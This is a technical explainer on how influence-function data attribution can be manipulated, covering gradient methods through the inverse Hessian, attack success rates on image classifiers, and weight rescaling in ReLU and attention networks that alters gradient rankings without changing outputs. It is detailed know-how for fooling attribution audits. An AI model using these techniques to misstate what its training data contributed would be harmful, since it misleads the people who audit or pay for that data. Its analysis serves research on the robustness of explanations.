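Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, records every operation from the parameters to the loss, then applies the chain rule backwards through the record. The record is short for a linear classifier's training loss, but the attack loss involves the inverse of a very large matrix.

The classifiers in this experiment have one weight per class for each of 2,048 image features, giving 20,480 weights for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 206,848 for the 101 classes of Caltech-101, another collection of photographs. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For Caltech-101, that is about 43 billion entries, or 171 GB at four bytes each.

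Just computing the scores therefore requires a way around the full Hessian. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector $w$ without writing the Hessian down, because $Hw$ is the gradient of the dot product $\nabla_\theta L\cdot w$ with $w$ held constant. Koh and Liang used such products to find $H^{-1}v$ by successive approximation. In one version, each round replaces the current guess $u$ with

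$$u+(v-Hu)$$

The correction in brackets vanishes when $Hu=v$, which is when $u=H^{-1}v$. (The curvature must be small enough for the corrections not to overshoot, which one can arrange by dividing the loss by a constant.)

This works for computing scores, but differentiating them by ordinary backpropagation requires storing every round, each of which already contains a derivative of a gradient. Memory use therefore grows with the number of rounds. Treating the inverse Hessian as a constant would save this memory but give the wrong gradient, because the curvature changes with the weights.

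### Freezing two vectors

Yadav and colleagues get around this by differentiating the inverse on paper. With $S$ held fixed for one step, the attack loss is a weighted sum of influence scores. The weight $a_z$ is $-1$ for the target example, $1/|S|$ for each member of $S$, and zero for everything else. Gathering the gradients gives

$$v_1=\sum_{\text{test}}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta),\qquad v_2=\sum_{z}a_z\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\qquad \ell=v_1^{\top}H^{-1}v_2$$

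For a more complicated attack loss, $a_z$ can be the loss's derivative with respect to the score of $z$, which gives the weighted sum the same gradient as the loss. Yadav and colleagues say that the values also match, which is true for their own loss but not for every loss. If the loss is the square of a score, for example, the weighted sum is twice the loss. This mismatch doesn't affect descent, which uses only the gradient.

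All three parts of $\ell$ depend on the parameters. Let $\partial$ stand for the derivative with respect to any one weight. The product rule gives a term for each part, and the only unfamiliar one is $\partial(H^{-1})$. Since $HH^{-1}$ is always the identity matrix, its derivative is zero:

$$(\partial H)H^{-1}+H\,\partial(H^{-1})=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\partial(H^{-1})=-H^{-1}(\partial H)H^{-1}$$

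Now write $u_1=H^{-1}v_1$ and $u_2=H^{-1}v_2$. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the full derivative is

$$\partial\ell=(\partial v_1)^{\top}u_2+u_1^{\top}(\partial v_2)-u_1^{\top}(\partial H)u_2$$

The inverse now appears only inside $u_1$ and $u_2$, which at the current parameters are two lists of numbers. The software can compute them by successive approximation, discard the record of how it got them, and treat them as constants. This is what freezing means. It then applies ordinary backpropagation to a substitute loss:

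$$\bar\ell(\theta)=v_1^{\top}u_2+u_1^{\top}v_2-u_1^{\top}Hu_2$$

At the current parameters, each of the three products equals $v_1^{\top}H^{-1}v_2$, so the substitute, which subtracts the third, has the same value as the original. The substitute's gradient is the expression for $\partial\ell$ above.

A model with one parameter makes this easy to check. Let $v_1=\theta+1$, $v_2=2\theta$ and $H=\theta^2$. The original loss is then $2+2/\theta$, which at $\theta=2$ has the value 3 and the slope $-0.5$. At that point $v_1=3$, $v_2=4$ and $H=4$, so the frozen numbers are $u_1=0.75$ and $u_2=1$, and the substitute is

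$$\bar\ell(\theta)=(\theta+1)+1.5\,\theta-0.75\,\theta^2$$

The substitute's value at $\theta=2$ is $3+3-3=3$, and its slope is $1+1.5-3=-0.5$, which is correct. Leaving out the Hessian term would give a slope of $+2.5$, so a descent step would move $\theta$ the wrong way. The substitute matches the true loss only at the current point. At $\theta=3$ the substitute is 1.75 and the true loss is 2.67, so the method must recompute both frozen vectors after every step.

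The preprint's pseudocode for this step contradicts its derivation by swapping the frozen vectors in the first two terms, which gives $v_1^{\top}u_1+u_2^{\top}v_2-u_1^{\top}Hu_2$. In the example, this expression has a value of 3.25 instead of 3 and a slope of $-0.25$ instead of $-0.5$. The swap is probably a typo, since the formula in the main text is correct. Because all the vectors have the same length, code copied from the pseudocode would run without raising an error. Checking that $\bar\ell$ equals the original loss at the current parameters would reveal the mistake.

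The scoring pseudocode also omits a minus sign that the pseudocode for the substitute loss includes in $v_1$. Anyone who combined the two as printed would select $S$ with one sign and descend with the other, pushing the target example down.

With consistent signs, computing one gradient takes five steps:

1. Add up the test gradients to get $v_1$, and solve for $u_1$.
2. Take the dot product of $u_1$ with each training example's gradient, which gives every example's influence score.
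3. Find the examples that score above the target, and set the weights $a_z$.
4. Compute $v_2$ as the gradient of the weighted training loss, and solve for $u_2$.
5. Freeze $u_1$ and $u_2$, build the substitute loss, and backpropagate through it.

The number of targets hardly affects the amount of computation. For a hundred targets, one adds up a hundred sets of weights before step 4 and still solves only two systems of equations.

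According to UCSD ML, one forward and backward pass for the 206,000-parameter model didn't fit on a 12 GB graphics card before this change, but takes 7 GB with it. For a 5,000-parameter model, the change cuts memory use from 8 GB to 1.7 GB.

Manipulating other kinds of explanation can involve the same difficulty. A counterfactual explanation is a change to a person's data that would have altered a model's decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. An algorithm finds this change by optimisation, so training a model to distort the result requires differentiating through an optimum. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) does this by implicit differentiation, which obtains the derivative from the conditions that hold at the optimum, regardless of the steps the algorithm took to reach it. This method also needs an inverse Hessian. For larger feature sets, the paper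 suggests keeping only the Hessian's diagonal, which is trivial to invert, whereas Yadav and colleagues use products with the whole matrix.

Estimators that don't use the Hessian are easier to differentiate. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient $g_a$ and the gradient $g_b$ of the input under study. The derivative of the dot product $g_a\cdot g_b$ is $H_a g_b+H_b g_a$, where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the loss on those two examples alone. The derivative of the cosine has two more terms of the same kind, which account for the gradients' lengths. All four terms are Hessian-vector products, which can be computed without solving any equations. TracIn adds up dot products of gradients, so it can be differentiated in a similar way.

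### The search

Each run of the search starts from random parameters and takes 100 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. The preprint's pseudocode for this loop has no step that keeps the model within the radius. Clipping is a common way to do this. It moves the parameters back to the edge of the ball whenever a step leaves it. For example, if the radius is 0.5 in ordinary straight-line distance and a step puts the model 0.8 away from the honest one, clipping multiplies the displacement by 0.625 and keeps its direction.

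The attack loss isn't convex, so the result of a run depends on its starting point. Yadav and colleagues use five starting points for every attack, and they try learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 and radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At 0.01, this takes a model with 20,480 weights a straight-line distance of 1.4, nearly three times the largest radius. If the radii are also straight-line distances, a search with clipping would reach the boundary on the first step and then mostly move along it.

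Yadav and colleagues say one forward and backward pass takes about two minutes, so a run of 100 steps would take a little over three hours. Trying every combination of start, learning rate and radius for one target would take 4,000 steps, or five and a half days on one graphics card. Smaller models are presumably faster, and the runs are independent, so someone with several cards could do them in parallel. The expense is modest for a company that trains its own models, as long as the payment at stake is more than a few dollars.

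### A hard radius or a penalty

Yadav and colleagues limit the search to models close to the honest model, because nearby models should have similar accuracy, and measure accuracy only after the search. This distance limit is easy to enforce by clipping each step to a ball around the honest model. An accuracy limit would be awkward to enforce because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

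For a linear classifier, the radius $C$ limits how much the outputs can change on any possible input. If $C$ is a straight-line distance and an input's features have length $\|x\|$, the difference between two classes' totals can change by at most $\sqrt2\,C\,\|x\|$. The predicted label therefore stays the same if its lead over every other class is larger than that.

If $\|x\|$ is 20, a radius of 0.05 allows a change of 1.4, so any label predicted by the honest model will stay the same if it is at least 4.2 times as probable as the runner-up. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of 14, and the guarantee becomes very weak because it covers only labels that are over a million times as probable as the runner-up.

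These are worst cases. A random displacement of 0.5, spread over the 20,480 weights of the CIFAR-10 model, would typically change a class's total for this input by about 0.07, compared with 10 in the worst case. But the search direction isn't random, so the accuracy still has to be measured.

The general problem does not define distance, and the definition matters. If the limit were a change of 0.05 per weight, changing all 20,480 weights by that amount would give a straight-line distance of about 7.

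A radius can also be too strict, because it rules out distant models that make the same predictions. Dividing a linear model's weights by ten preserves every label but moves the weight vector by 90% of its length. Distance is even less closely tied to behaviour in a deep network, where rescaling can move the parameters a long way without changing any output.

Most work on manipulating explanations of deep networks uses a penalty instead of a radius. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) deals with explanations that highlight the parts of an input behind a prediction. It starts from a pretrained network and continues training on the ordinary classification loss plus a coefficient times a term that rewards misleading explanations. The equivalent for influence scores would be

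$$\min_{\theta'}\ L_{\text{train}}(\theta')+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta')$$

The training loss penalises wrong answers, but it doesn't compare the manipulated model's predictions with the honest model's. The manipulated model could correct some of the honest model's errors and make new ones elsewhere without increasing the loss. No value of $\lambda$ guarantees a particular accuracy either.

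*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), which is about manipulating pictures of what a network's internal units respond to, replaces the classification loss with the cross-entropy between the original and altered networks' outputs on the training data. This term is smallest when the two networks give the same probabilities, so it comes closer than the classification loss to keeping those probabilities fixed. The match is still only approximate, and the term doesn't directly limit changes in the outputs on other inputs.

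On a linear softmax model, this matching term would work against the attack, because identical probabilities mean identical influence scores. The manipulator could therefore only look for a small change in the probabilities that shifts the scores enough. This conflict may not arise in a deep network, because matching the outputs doesn't determine the gradients.

For convex problems, under suitable conditions, a penalty with a well-chosen coefficient gives the same answer as a hard limit. The attack loss isn't convex, so such a coefficient may not exist. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which none does. The

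problem is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le 0.5$, and the answer is $x=\pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x+c\sin x$ over the same interval, and no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

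For a manipulator, the similar problem would be a penalty that, whatever its coefficient, gives either a model with nearly honest scores or one with obviously damaged predictions. It is unknown whether this happens with influence scores. Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it takes trial and error. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, it took seven training runs to find a coefficient that removed the required half of a network's weights.

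Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit explicitly and letting the coefficient adjust during training, so that it rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is below it. A manipulator could use this method to cap the average change in probability on a list of inputs, which would control predictions more directly than a radius does. The cap would apply only to those inputs, and they acknowledge that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

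One can also alternate between the two objectives. Han and Tsvetkov did this for a benign purpose with BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained it to classify sentences as short or long, after adding a misleading first word that matched the label 90% of the time. Training sentences with the same first word as the sentence under study had more influence on it than those with the other word, by 0.093 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model to reduce this gap, which brought it close to zero each time. Ordinary training then partly reopened it, and the final gap was 0.035.

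They wanted the predictions to change, and accuracy on sentences where the first word was uninformative rose from 76.0% to 80.5%. So the experiment shows that one can train a deep network on a measure of influence, but not that its predictions can stay the same during that training. The gap also reopened, which suggests that someone who manipulates scores this way would probably lose part of the effect if anyone trained the model further.

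## How often does the targeted method succeed, and which examples cannot be moved?

Yadav and colleagues moved between 64% and 88% of randomly chosen training images to first place in the influence ranking, depending on the dataset, while lowering the model's accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Without that limit, they moved between 85% and 94%. It is unclear whether the remaining images are impossible to move or the search failed, but they prove that immovable examples can exist.

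### The main experiment

The experiment used three photo datasets, CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 and Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cats and dogs). The original model for each was a linear classifier on ResNet50 features. Yadav and colleagues split each test set into two halves with the same mix of classes. They optimised influence scores on one half and measured accuracy on the other.

For each dataset they drew 50 training images at random from outside the top-k and ran a separate attack on each. The success rate is the share of the 50 that reached the top-k. Every success has its own manipulated model, so a rate of 88% doesn't mean that one model promotes 44 images at once. For $k=1$, where only first place counts, the results were:

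| Dataset | Training images | Honest accuracy | Success, accuracy drop of 3 points or less | Success, no accuracy limit | Accuracy drop without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

The paper's introduction reports a maximum success rate of 94% "without much accuracy drop". That figure is for Pet without the accuracy limit, where the method raises the error rate from 7.8% to 13.2%. The comparable figure within the limit is 88%. Even the 3-point drop that the limit allows is large for a classifier this accurate. On Caltech-101, the error rate could rise from 5.1% to 8.1%, which somebody comparing the two models would probably notice. Yadav and colleagues don't report how many images changed label, so these success rates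 apply only if keeping predictions fixed means keeping accuracy similar, which is the loosest definition.

Fifty targets per dataset is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 64% success rate on CIFAR-10 runs from about 50% to 76%, and for the 88% on Pet from about 76% to 94%. The difference between those two datasets is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rate for Caltech-101 could plausibly be similar to either. The 85% reported for Caltech-101 would be 42.5 images out of 50, so it may come from a different number of targets.

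Reporting the best of several runs is reasonable because a manipulator who knows the test set can check the target's rank before releasing the model and discard the failures. The published rates may understate what a manipulator could achieve, because they seem to be based on one manipulation radius for all 50 targets, and a manipulator could choose the best radius for each.

Yadav and colleagues expected smaller training sets to be easier to manipulate, because each example has fewer others to outrank, and the smallest set, Pet, does have the highest success rate. But the datasets also differ in their number of classes, and therefore in how many weights the manipulator can adjust. The Pet model has about 21 weights per training image, and the CIFAR-10 model has 0.4. Running the attack on a random 3,680 images from CIFAR-10 would separate the effect of training-set size from the other differences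 between the datasets.

Having so many weights also makes the original scores less reliable. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions are often imprecise when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and that they tend to underestimate the effect of removing data. This happens even with logistic regression. The Pet and Caltech-101 models have 20 to 30 times as many weights as images, so their original rankings may have been a poor guide to the effect of retraining. The attack clearly changes the scores on those datasets, but it may not be replacing correct scores with wrong ones. CIFAR-10 is a better test in this respect, and the attack's success rate within the accuracy limit is lowest there.

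No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. The attacks by Do and colleagues and Gao and colleagues manipulate the data, so they don't confirm these success rates. The abstract of the 2026 conference version describes the same kinds of models and data as the preprint and doesn't mention deep networks or other estimators.

### Comparison with simpler attacks

The baseline retrains the model with extra weight on the target example. It never put a target in first place on any dataset, even though Yadav and colleagues tried weights from 10 to $10^{18}$. At the top of that range, nearly every training batch consists of 256 copies of the target image.

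For $k=300$, the baseline succeeded mostly at the expense of the model's accuracy. It got all the Pet targets and 84% of the Caltech-101 targets into the top 300, but accuracy fell by 87.3 points to 4.9% on Pet and by 93.6 points to 1.3% on Caltech-101. Those accuracies are not much better than guessing among 37 or 101 classes. Within the 3-point limit on accuracy loss, the baseline succeeded for 10% of the Pet targets, 8% of the Caltech-101 targets and none of the CIFAR-10 targets.

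Beating this baseline is therefore not very informative. A more useful comparison comes from the ablation study, which builds up the attack one component at a time. These are the success rates for $k=10$, within the 3-point limit and then without it, with the accuracy drop for the unlimited case in brackets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Pet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's score | 44%, 64% (15.9) | 64%, 70% (15.2) | 52%, 72% (11.7) |
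| Also lower the current top 10 | 60%, 72% (20.0) | 74%, 74% (1.6) | 68%, 68% (3.6) |
| Lower everything above the target instead | 60%, 80% (6.0) | 88%, 88% (2.1) | 74%, 77% (8.3) |
| Also try several random starts | 64%, 90% (5.5) | 88%, 94% (5.3) | 74%, 85% (7.1) |

Raising only the target's score works for about half of the images. Within the accuracy limit, most of the remaining improvement on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101 comes from lowering competitors' scores. The success rate on Pet also rises 14 points when the attack lowers the scores of all higher-ranked examples instead of just the top ten. Using several random starts adds only 4 points on CIFAR-10 (two images) and nothing on the other datasets. It helps more without the accuracy limit and with a larger search region.

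The accuracy drops in the unlimited case are only rough estimates of how much accuracy must be lost to succeed. For Caltech-101, an 85% success rate comes with a drop of 7.1 points here but 3.8 points in the $k=1$ experiment. A model that ranks its target first also ranks it in the top ten, so the successful models from the $k=1$ experiment would also have counted as successes for $k=10$.

Relaxing the goal from first place to the top 300 made little difference to the full attack. Within the accuracy limit, success on CIFAR-10 rose from 64% to 76%, but on Pet and Caltech-101 it didn't change. The top 300 is 8% of Pet's training set, so the failed targets there apparently ended well short of first place. This is consistent with the attack loss, which is always set to move the target to first place, so a run that can raise a target's rank can usually raise it to the top.

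### Several targets and an unseen test set

A vendor with a hundred images benefits if any of them ranks in the top $k$ by influence. To test this case, Yadav and colleagues drew random target sets of different sizes and looked for a single model that would raise the scores of the whole set while staying within 3 points of the honest model's accuracy. Sets of 100 targets did best at every $k$ they tried, which they attribute to a larger set having more candidates for the same top-$k$ places.

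The paper defines the success rate as the fraction of the target set that reaches the top-k, and reports that it falls as $k$ grows. The definition and the trend can't both be right for a given model, because any target in the top 10 is also in the top 100. With 100 targets and $k=1$, the rate as defined also couldn't exceed 1%. The reported rate is probably the share of top-k places that targets occupy, which would fit both the trend and the paper's explanation. That share is also more relevant to a scheme that pays the top-k, since it shows how much of the money goes to the colluding vendor.

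To simulate a manipulator who doesn't know which test set the scores will use, Yadav and colleagues optimised the model on one half of the test images and computed the ranking on the other half. The targets ranked lower on the second half, so the attack transferred poorly for small $k$ but better as $k$ grew. For example, a target that drops from 1st to 80th place loses a prize for first place but still earns full payment if the scheme pays the top 300.

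Some of this fall might happen without any manipulation. Near the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples nearly cancel, and the gradients of a fresh test set from the same source should nearly cancel too. The whole ranking depends on the remainder, which is partly sampling noise that differs from one test set to the next. The unmanipulated model's top images on one half may therefore lose their places on the other half. Measuring how far they fall would show how much of the fall is specific to the attack.

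### Why extreme examples are easier to move

Images that start near the top or bottom of the honest ranking are easier to move to first place than images in the middle. This is expected near the top but surprising near the bottom, where the most harmful examples are. Yadav and colleagues found that scores at both extremes respond more strongly to changes in the model's parameters.

A rough calculation suggests why. Let $\bar g$ be the average test gradient and $g_z$ the gradient of the training example $z$. With the sign chosen so that positive means helpful, the average score per test example is

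$$s(z)=\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

Now move the parameters by a small displacement $\delta$. If the test set resembles the training set, the average test gradient changes by about $H\delta$. The Hessian and $g_z$ change as well, but those changes barely matter because they are multiplied by $\bar g$, which is close to zero at the honest model. The new score is therefore about

$$s(z)+(H\delta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_z=s(z)+\delta\cdot g_z$$

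How far an example moves depends on the length of its gradient and whether the displacement points in the same direction, not on its honest score. Examples with extreme scores, positive or negative, tend to have long gradients, so a small displacement can move them a long way.

The model probably classifies many of the examples in the middle correctly and with near certainty, so their gradients are short. If a two-class model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.4 for one image and 0.002 for another, and both images have features of the same length, the same displacement can move the first image's score up to 200 times as far as the second's.

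To first order, $\delta\cdot g_z$ is also the increase in the loss on $z$. So the manipulator makes an example look more valuable by making the model worse at it, which is the opposite of what the baseline does. The approximation should be best on CIFAR-10. On Pet and Caltech-101, the model has enough weights to fit the training images much better than the test images, so $\bar g$ may not be small.

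Success rates for random targets may understate the risk from a vendor, which can choose the images in its collection with the largest gradients and avoid those that are hard to move.

### An example that no model can promote

Yadav and colleagues also prove that for logistic regression and any $k$, there is a training set, test set and target example for which no weights put the target in the top-k.

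Their construction uses $d$ features and no constant term. Let $e_1$ be the input whose first feature is 1 and whose other features are 0. The test set contains only this input, with the label 1. The training set has $d+1$ examples:

- the target, which is an exact copy of the test example, $(e_1,1)$
- a blocking example with the features reversed and the same label, $(-e_1,1)$
- for each of the other $d-1$ features, one example in which only that feature is 1, with either label.

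Write $a$ for the model's first weight and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function. The test example and the target have the same gradient, $-\sigma(-a)\,e_1$. The blocking example has the gradient $\sigma(a)\,e_1$, which points the opposite way whatever $a$ is. The remaining examples involve other weights, so their influence on the test example is zero. The Hessian is diagonal, and its first entry is $2\sigma(a)\sigma(-a)/(d+1)$. Using Koh and Liang's formula with its minus sign gives

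$$\mathcal I(\text{target})=-\frac{\sigma(-a)^2\,(d+1)}{2\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)}=-\frac{d+1}{2}\,e^{-a}$$

$$\mathcal I(\text{blocking})=\frac{\sigma(-a)\,\sigma(a)\,(d+1)}{2\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)}=\frac{d+1}{2}$$

The target's score is negative for every $a$, and the blocking example's score is a positive constant. (The preprint's formulas for these scores have small errors in the constants, but the signs are correct.) The blocking example therefore ranks first, the unrelated examples tie at zero, and the target ranks last. With $d$ examples always above it, the target can't reach the top $k$ for any $k$ up to $d$. Yadav and colleagues extend the result to every $k$ by adding $k$ copies of the blocking example.

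Damping doesn't help the manipulator. When two examples have the same nonzero gradient $g$, their influence on each other is $-g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, which is negative whenever the Hessian $H$ is positive definite. Damping only adds positive curvature, so the influence stays negative.

But a negative score in this formula means the example is helpful, so the theorem, taken literally, means that a perfect copy of the only test example can never rank among the most harmful examples. That would not be a problem for a vendor who wants to be paid for valuable data. If positive scores mean helpful, as in the paper's scoring algorithm, the signs flip and the copy ranks first under every model.

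The theorem still holds under that convention if the two examples swap roles, so that $(-e_1,1)$ is the target and $(e_1,1)$ is the blocking example. The target's score is then always $-(d+1)/2$, which puts it last, and extra copies of $(e_1,1)$ extend the result to larger $k$. This version is also more intuitive, because the gradient depends only on the product of the label and the features, so reversing the features has the same effect as reversing the label. The target is in effect a mislabelled copy of the test example, and no model can give it the highest score. The unrelated examples always score zero, so they cannot outrank the correct copy either.

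The proof depends on having a single test example. If we add $(-e_1,1)$ to the test set, the first entry of the total test gradient becomes $\sigma(a)-\sigma(-a)$, which is positive whenever $a$ is positive. Under the convention that positive means helpful, the mislabelled copy has a positive score, the correct copy has a negative one, and the others remain at zero. Any positive $a$ therefore ranks the formerly immovable example first. Ordinary training would set $a$ to zero, because the gradients of the two training examples that involve this weight cancel there.

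The test halves in the experiments contain between about 870 and 5,000 images, whose gradients point in many directions, so we can infer very little from the theorem about how common immovable examples are in real data. Even without an accuracy limit, the attack failed for 10% of the targets on CIFAR-10, 6% on Pet and 15% on Caltech-101. Some of those images may be impossible to promote, but a search of 100 steps from five starting points can also miss a solution. Distinguishing these cases would require proving, for a particular image and test set, that some number of other examples outrank the image under every possible model.

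## Can a deep network's gradients change while its output does not?

Yes. Rescaling makes one layer's weights larger and the next layer's smaller. This changes the gradients with respect to those weights but not the output on any input, so it can change any influence score that multiplies gradients together. In a linear classifier, the gradients can't change while the output stays the same, because the probabilities determine the gradients.

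The chain rule implies that a deep network's gradients can change while its output stays the same, and experiments on trained networks confirm this. However, those experiments rank parts of the network by gradient size and do not rank training examples by influence.

### Making one layer larger and the next smaller

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,t)$ when its total input is $t$. Doubling a positive input doubles the output, and a negative input gives zero either way, so for any positive $c$

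$$\text{relu}(ct)=c\,\text{relu}(t)$$

Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Each unit can have its own $c$.

If raising an incoming weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.002, then after rescaling with $c=2$ the same increase lowers the loss by only 0.001, because the outgoing weights are half as large. Multiplying an incoming weight by $c$ therefore divides its gradient by $c$. The rescaling also divides the outgoing weights by $c$, which multiplies their gradients by $c$.

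Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, write this rule for a whole network. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds the factor for each weight, so that the rescaled parameters are $\theta'=D\theta$. Then

$$\nabla_{\theta'}L=D^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L,\qquad H'=D^{-1}HD^{-1}$$

They derive the second rule for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, but it also holds for the Hessian itself. The dot product of a test gradient and a training gradient becomes $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}D^{-2}g_{\text{train}}$, so some weights contribute more to it than before and others less.

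The damping constant stays the same when the weights are rescaled. If an incoming weight has a curvature of 0.04, doubling the weight lowers the curvature to 0.01. Adding a damping constant of 0.01 increases the original curvature by a quarter but doubles the new one. An estimator that uses the Hessian may therefore only partly undo the rescaling.

Choosing the constant by a rule doesn't necessarily help. Pal and Rai study the Laplace approximation, a method for estimating a network's uncertainty, which adds a constant to the diagonal in the same way. A standard rule sets that constant from the training data. In their example, the network has one unit and two weights, and the squared inputs add up to the variance of the noise. The rule gives 0.41 when both weights are 1 and 0.22 when they are 2 and 0.5, even though the network computes the same function in both cases.

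### A network with two units

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and four weights:

$$f(x)=b_1\,\text{relu}(a_1x_1)+b_2\,\text{relu}(a_2x_2)$$

All the weights are 1. The residual is the output minus the correct value, and the loss is half the squared residual, so the gradient of the loss is the residual times the gradient of $f$. Training example A has input $(1,0)$ and residual 1, and training example B has input $(0,1)$ and residual 2. The test example has input $(1,1)$ and residual 1. The influence score is the dot product of the test example's loss gradient and the training example's loss gradient. TracIn computes the same product from one checkpoint and multiplies it by the learning rate.

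Now double $a_1$ and halve $b_1$. The gradients below list the entries for $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ in that order.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Output for A, B and the test input | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Gradient at A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 2, 0, 0) |
| Gradient at B | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| Gradient at the test input | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 2, 1, 1) |
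| Score of A | 2 | 4.25 |
| Score of B | 4 | 4 |

A overtakes B, though the output is still the same for every input. For a general constant $c$, A's score is $c^2+1/c^2$, which passes 4 when $c$ reaches about 1.93. The score has no upper limit, so the manipulator could raise it to a million.

The score of 4.25 is correct for the rescaled network. A further small training step on A would lower the test loss by about 4.25 times the learning rate. In terms of the original weights, that step uses a quarter of the learning rate for $a_1$ and four times the learning rate for $b_1$. The honest model was never trained that way, so the score is weak evidence of what A contributed to it.

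However, rescaling cannot produce every order of the training examples. If the training set also contains an example C with the same input as A and a residual of 3, C's gradient is three times A's whatever the rescaling constants are. C therefore scores three times as much as A, and A can never rank first. The same is true of any other change that preserves a single-output network's function and architecture, because A and C share an input and so have the same gradient of $f$.

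Small residuals are another obstacle, because rescaling changes how an example's gradient is spread over the weights but not the model's error on that example. If A's residual were 0.001 instead of 1, $c$ would have to be about 63 for A to overtake B.

In a larger network, the score is a sum over all the weights. When one unit is rescaled, the part from its incoming weights shrinks by a factor of $c^2$ and the part from its outgoing weights grows by the same factor. As $c$ increases, the ranking approaches the one given by those outgoing weights alone. A manipulator would therefore look for a unit that responds strongly to both the target and test examples, and weakly to the target's rivals. A and B are an extreme case, since each activates a unit that the other doesn't.

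### Queries and keys

The trick with single units depends on ReLU and fails for the smoother activation functions that many language models use. But those models contain attention heads, which allow a similar change.

An attention head computes how much each token (roughly, a word) should draw on the others. It uses one set of weights to compute a list of numbers called a query for each token, and another set to compute a list called a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. For example, a query of $(2,1)$ and a key of $(1,3)$ have a dot product of 5. If we double the query and halve the key, we get $(4,2)$ and $(0.5,1.5)$, which also have a dot product of 5.

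Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ (with any biases) leaves the network's output unchanged, but it divides the query gradients by $c$ and multiplies the key gradients by $c$. Each head's value and output weights, which determine what information the head passes on, can be rescaled in the same way. In Llama-style models, several heads may share one key, and those heads must use the same $c$. These models also have a pair of weights that can be rescaled this way in the layers between the attention layers.

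Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow a wider range of such changes. LoRA fine-tunes a large model by adding the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged. This can mix the adapter's components as well as stretch them, so anyone who computes scores from the adapter's weights alone has to account for a larger set of equivalent models.

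### What rescaling did to trained networks

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested rescaling on trained networks. Most of the tests ranked attention heads by the size of their gradients. Engineers use such rankings for pruning, which removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. In each test, Kim rescaled a network, confirmed that its output was the same, and checked whether the ranking had changed.

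The main set of 66 tests uses four kinds of language model (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), trained on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. Each test rescales one type of pair in one layer, with constants between 0.125 and 10 for the layer's 12 heads, and measures gradients on 128 examples. No predicted label changed, and the largest change in a raw output was 0.000015. Rounding causes these differences, and a manipulator could usually avoid them by choosing constants that are powers of two, since computers multiply by these exactly.

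The top three heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. This is no better than chance, because two random choices of three heads out of 12 also have a median of one in common. The overlap is larger when the constants are closer to 1. In a further 324 tests on DistilBERT, it averaged 79% with constants between 0.5 and 2, and 51% with constants between 0.125 and 10.

Kim also proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order. Suppose a head's query gradient has length $q$ and its key gradient has length $k$. Kim's score combines them, and after rescaling by $c$ its square is

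$$S^2=\frac{q^2}{c^2}+c^2k^2$$

The smallest possible value of $S^2$ is $2qk$, and a suitable $c$ gives any larger value. Every head has its own $c$, so one can choose each head's score separately and rank the heads in any order, as long as every score is above the largest of the heads' minimums. The proof requires both gradients to be nonzero. Kim used this method to exactly reverse the ranking of 12 heads in a DistilBERT model, with values of $c$ between 0.159 and 4.53 and no change in any predicted label.

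This theorem does not mean that rescaling can put training examples in any order. The separate constants belong to heads rather than to training examples, so any rescaling acts on all the examples at once. This is why A can never rank above C.

The largest effect was in an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim rescaled heads in every layer, then pruned both the original and the rescaled network by removing the 22 of 144 heads with the smallest gradients. Eighteen of the removed heads were the same in both networks. After pruning, the original network's accuracy was 50.92%, about the same as guessing, and the rescaled network's was 94.84%, close to the 95.18% it had before pruning.

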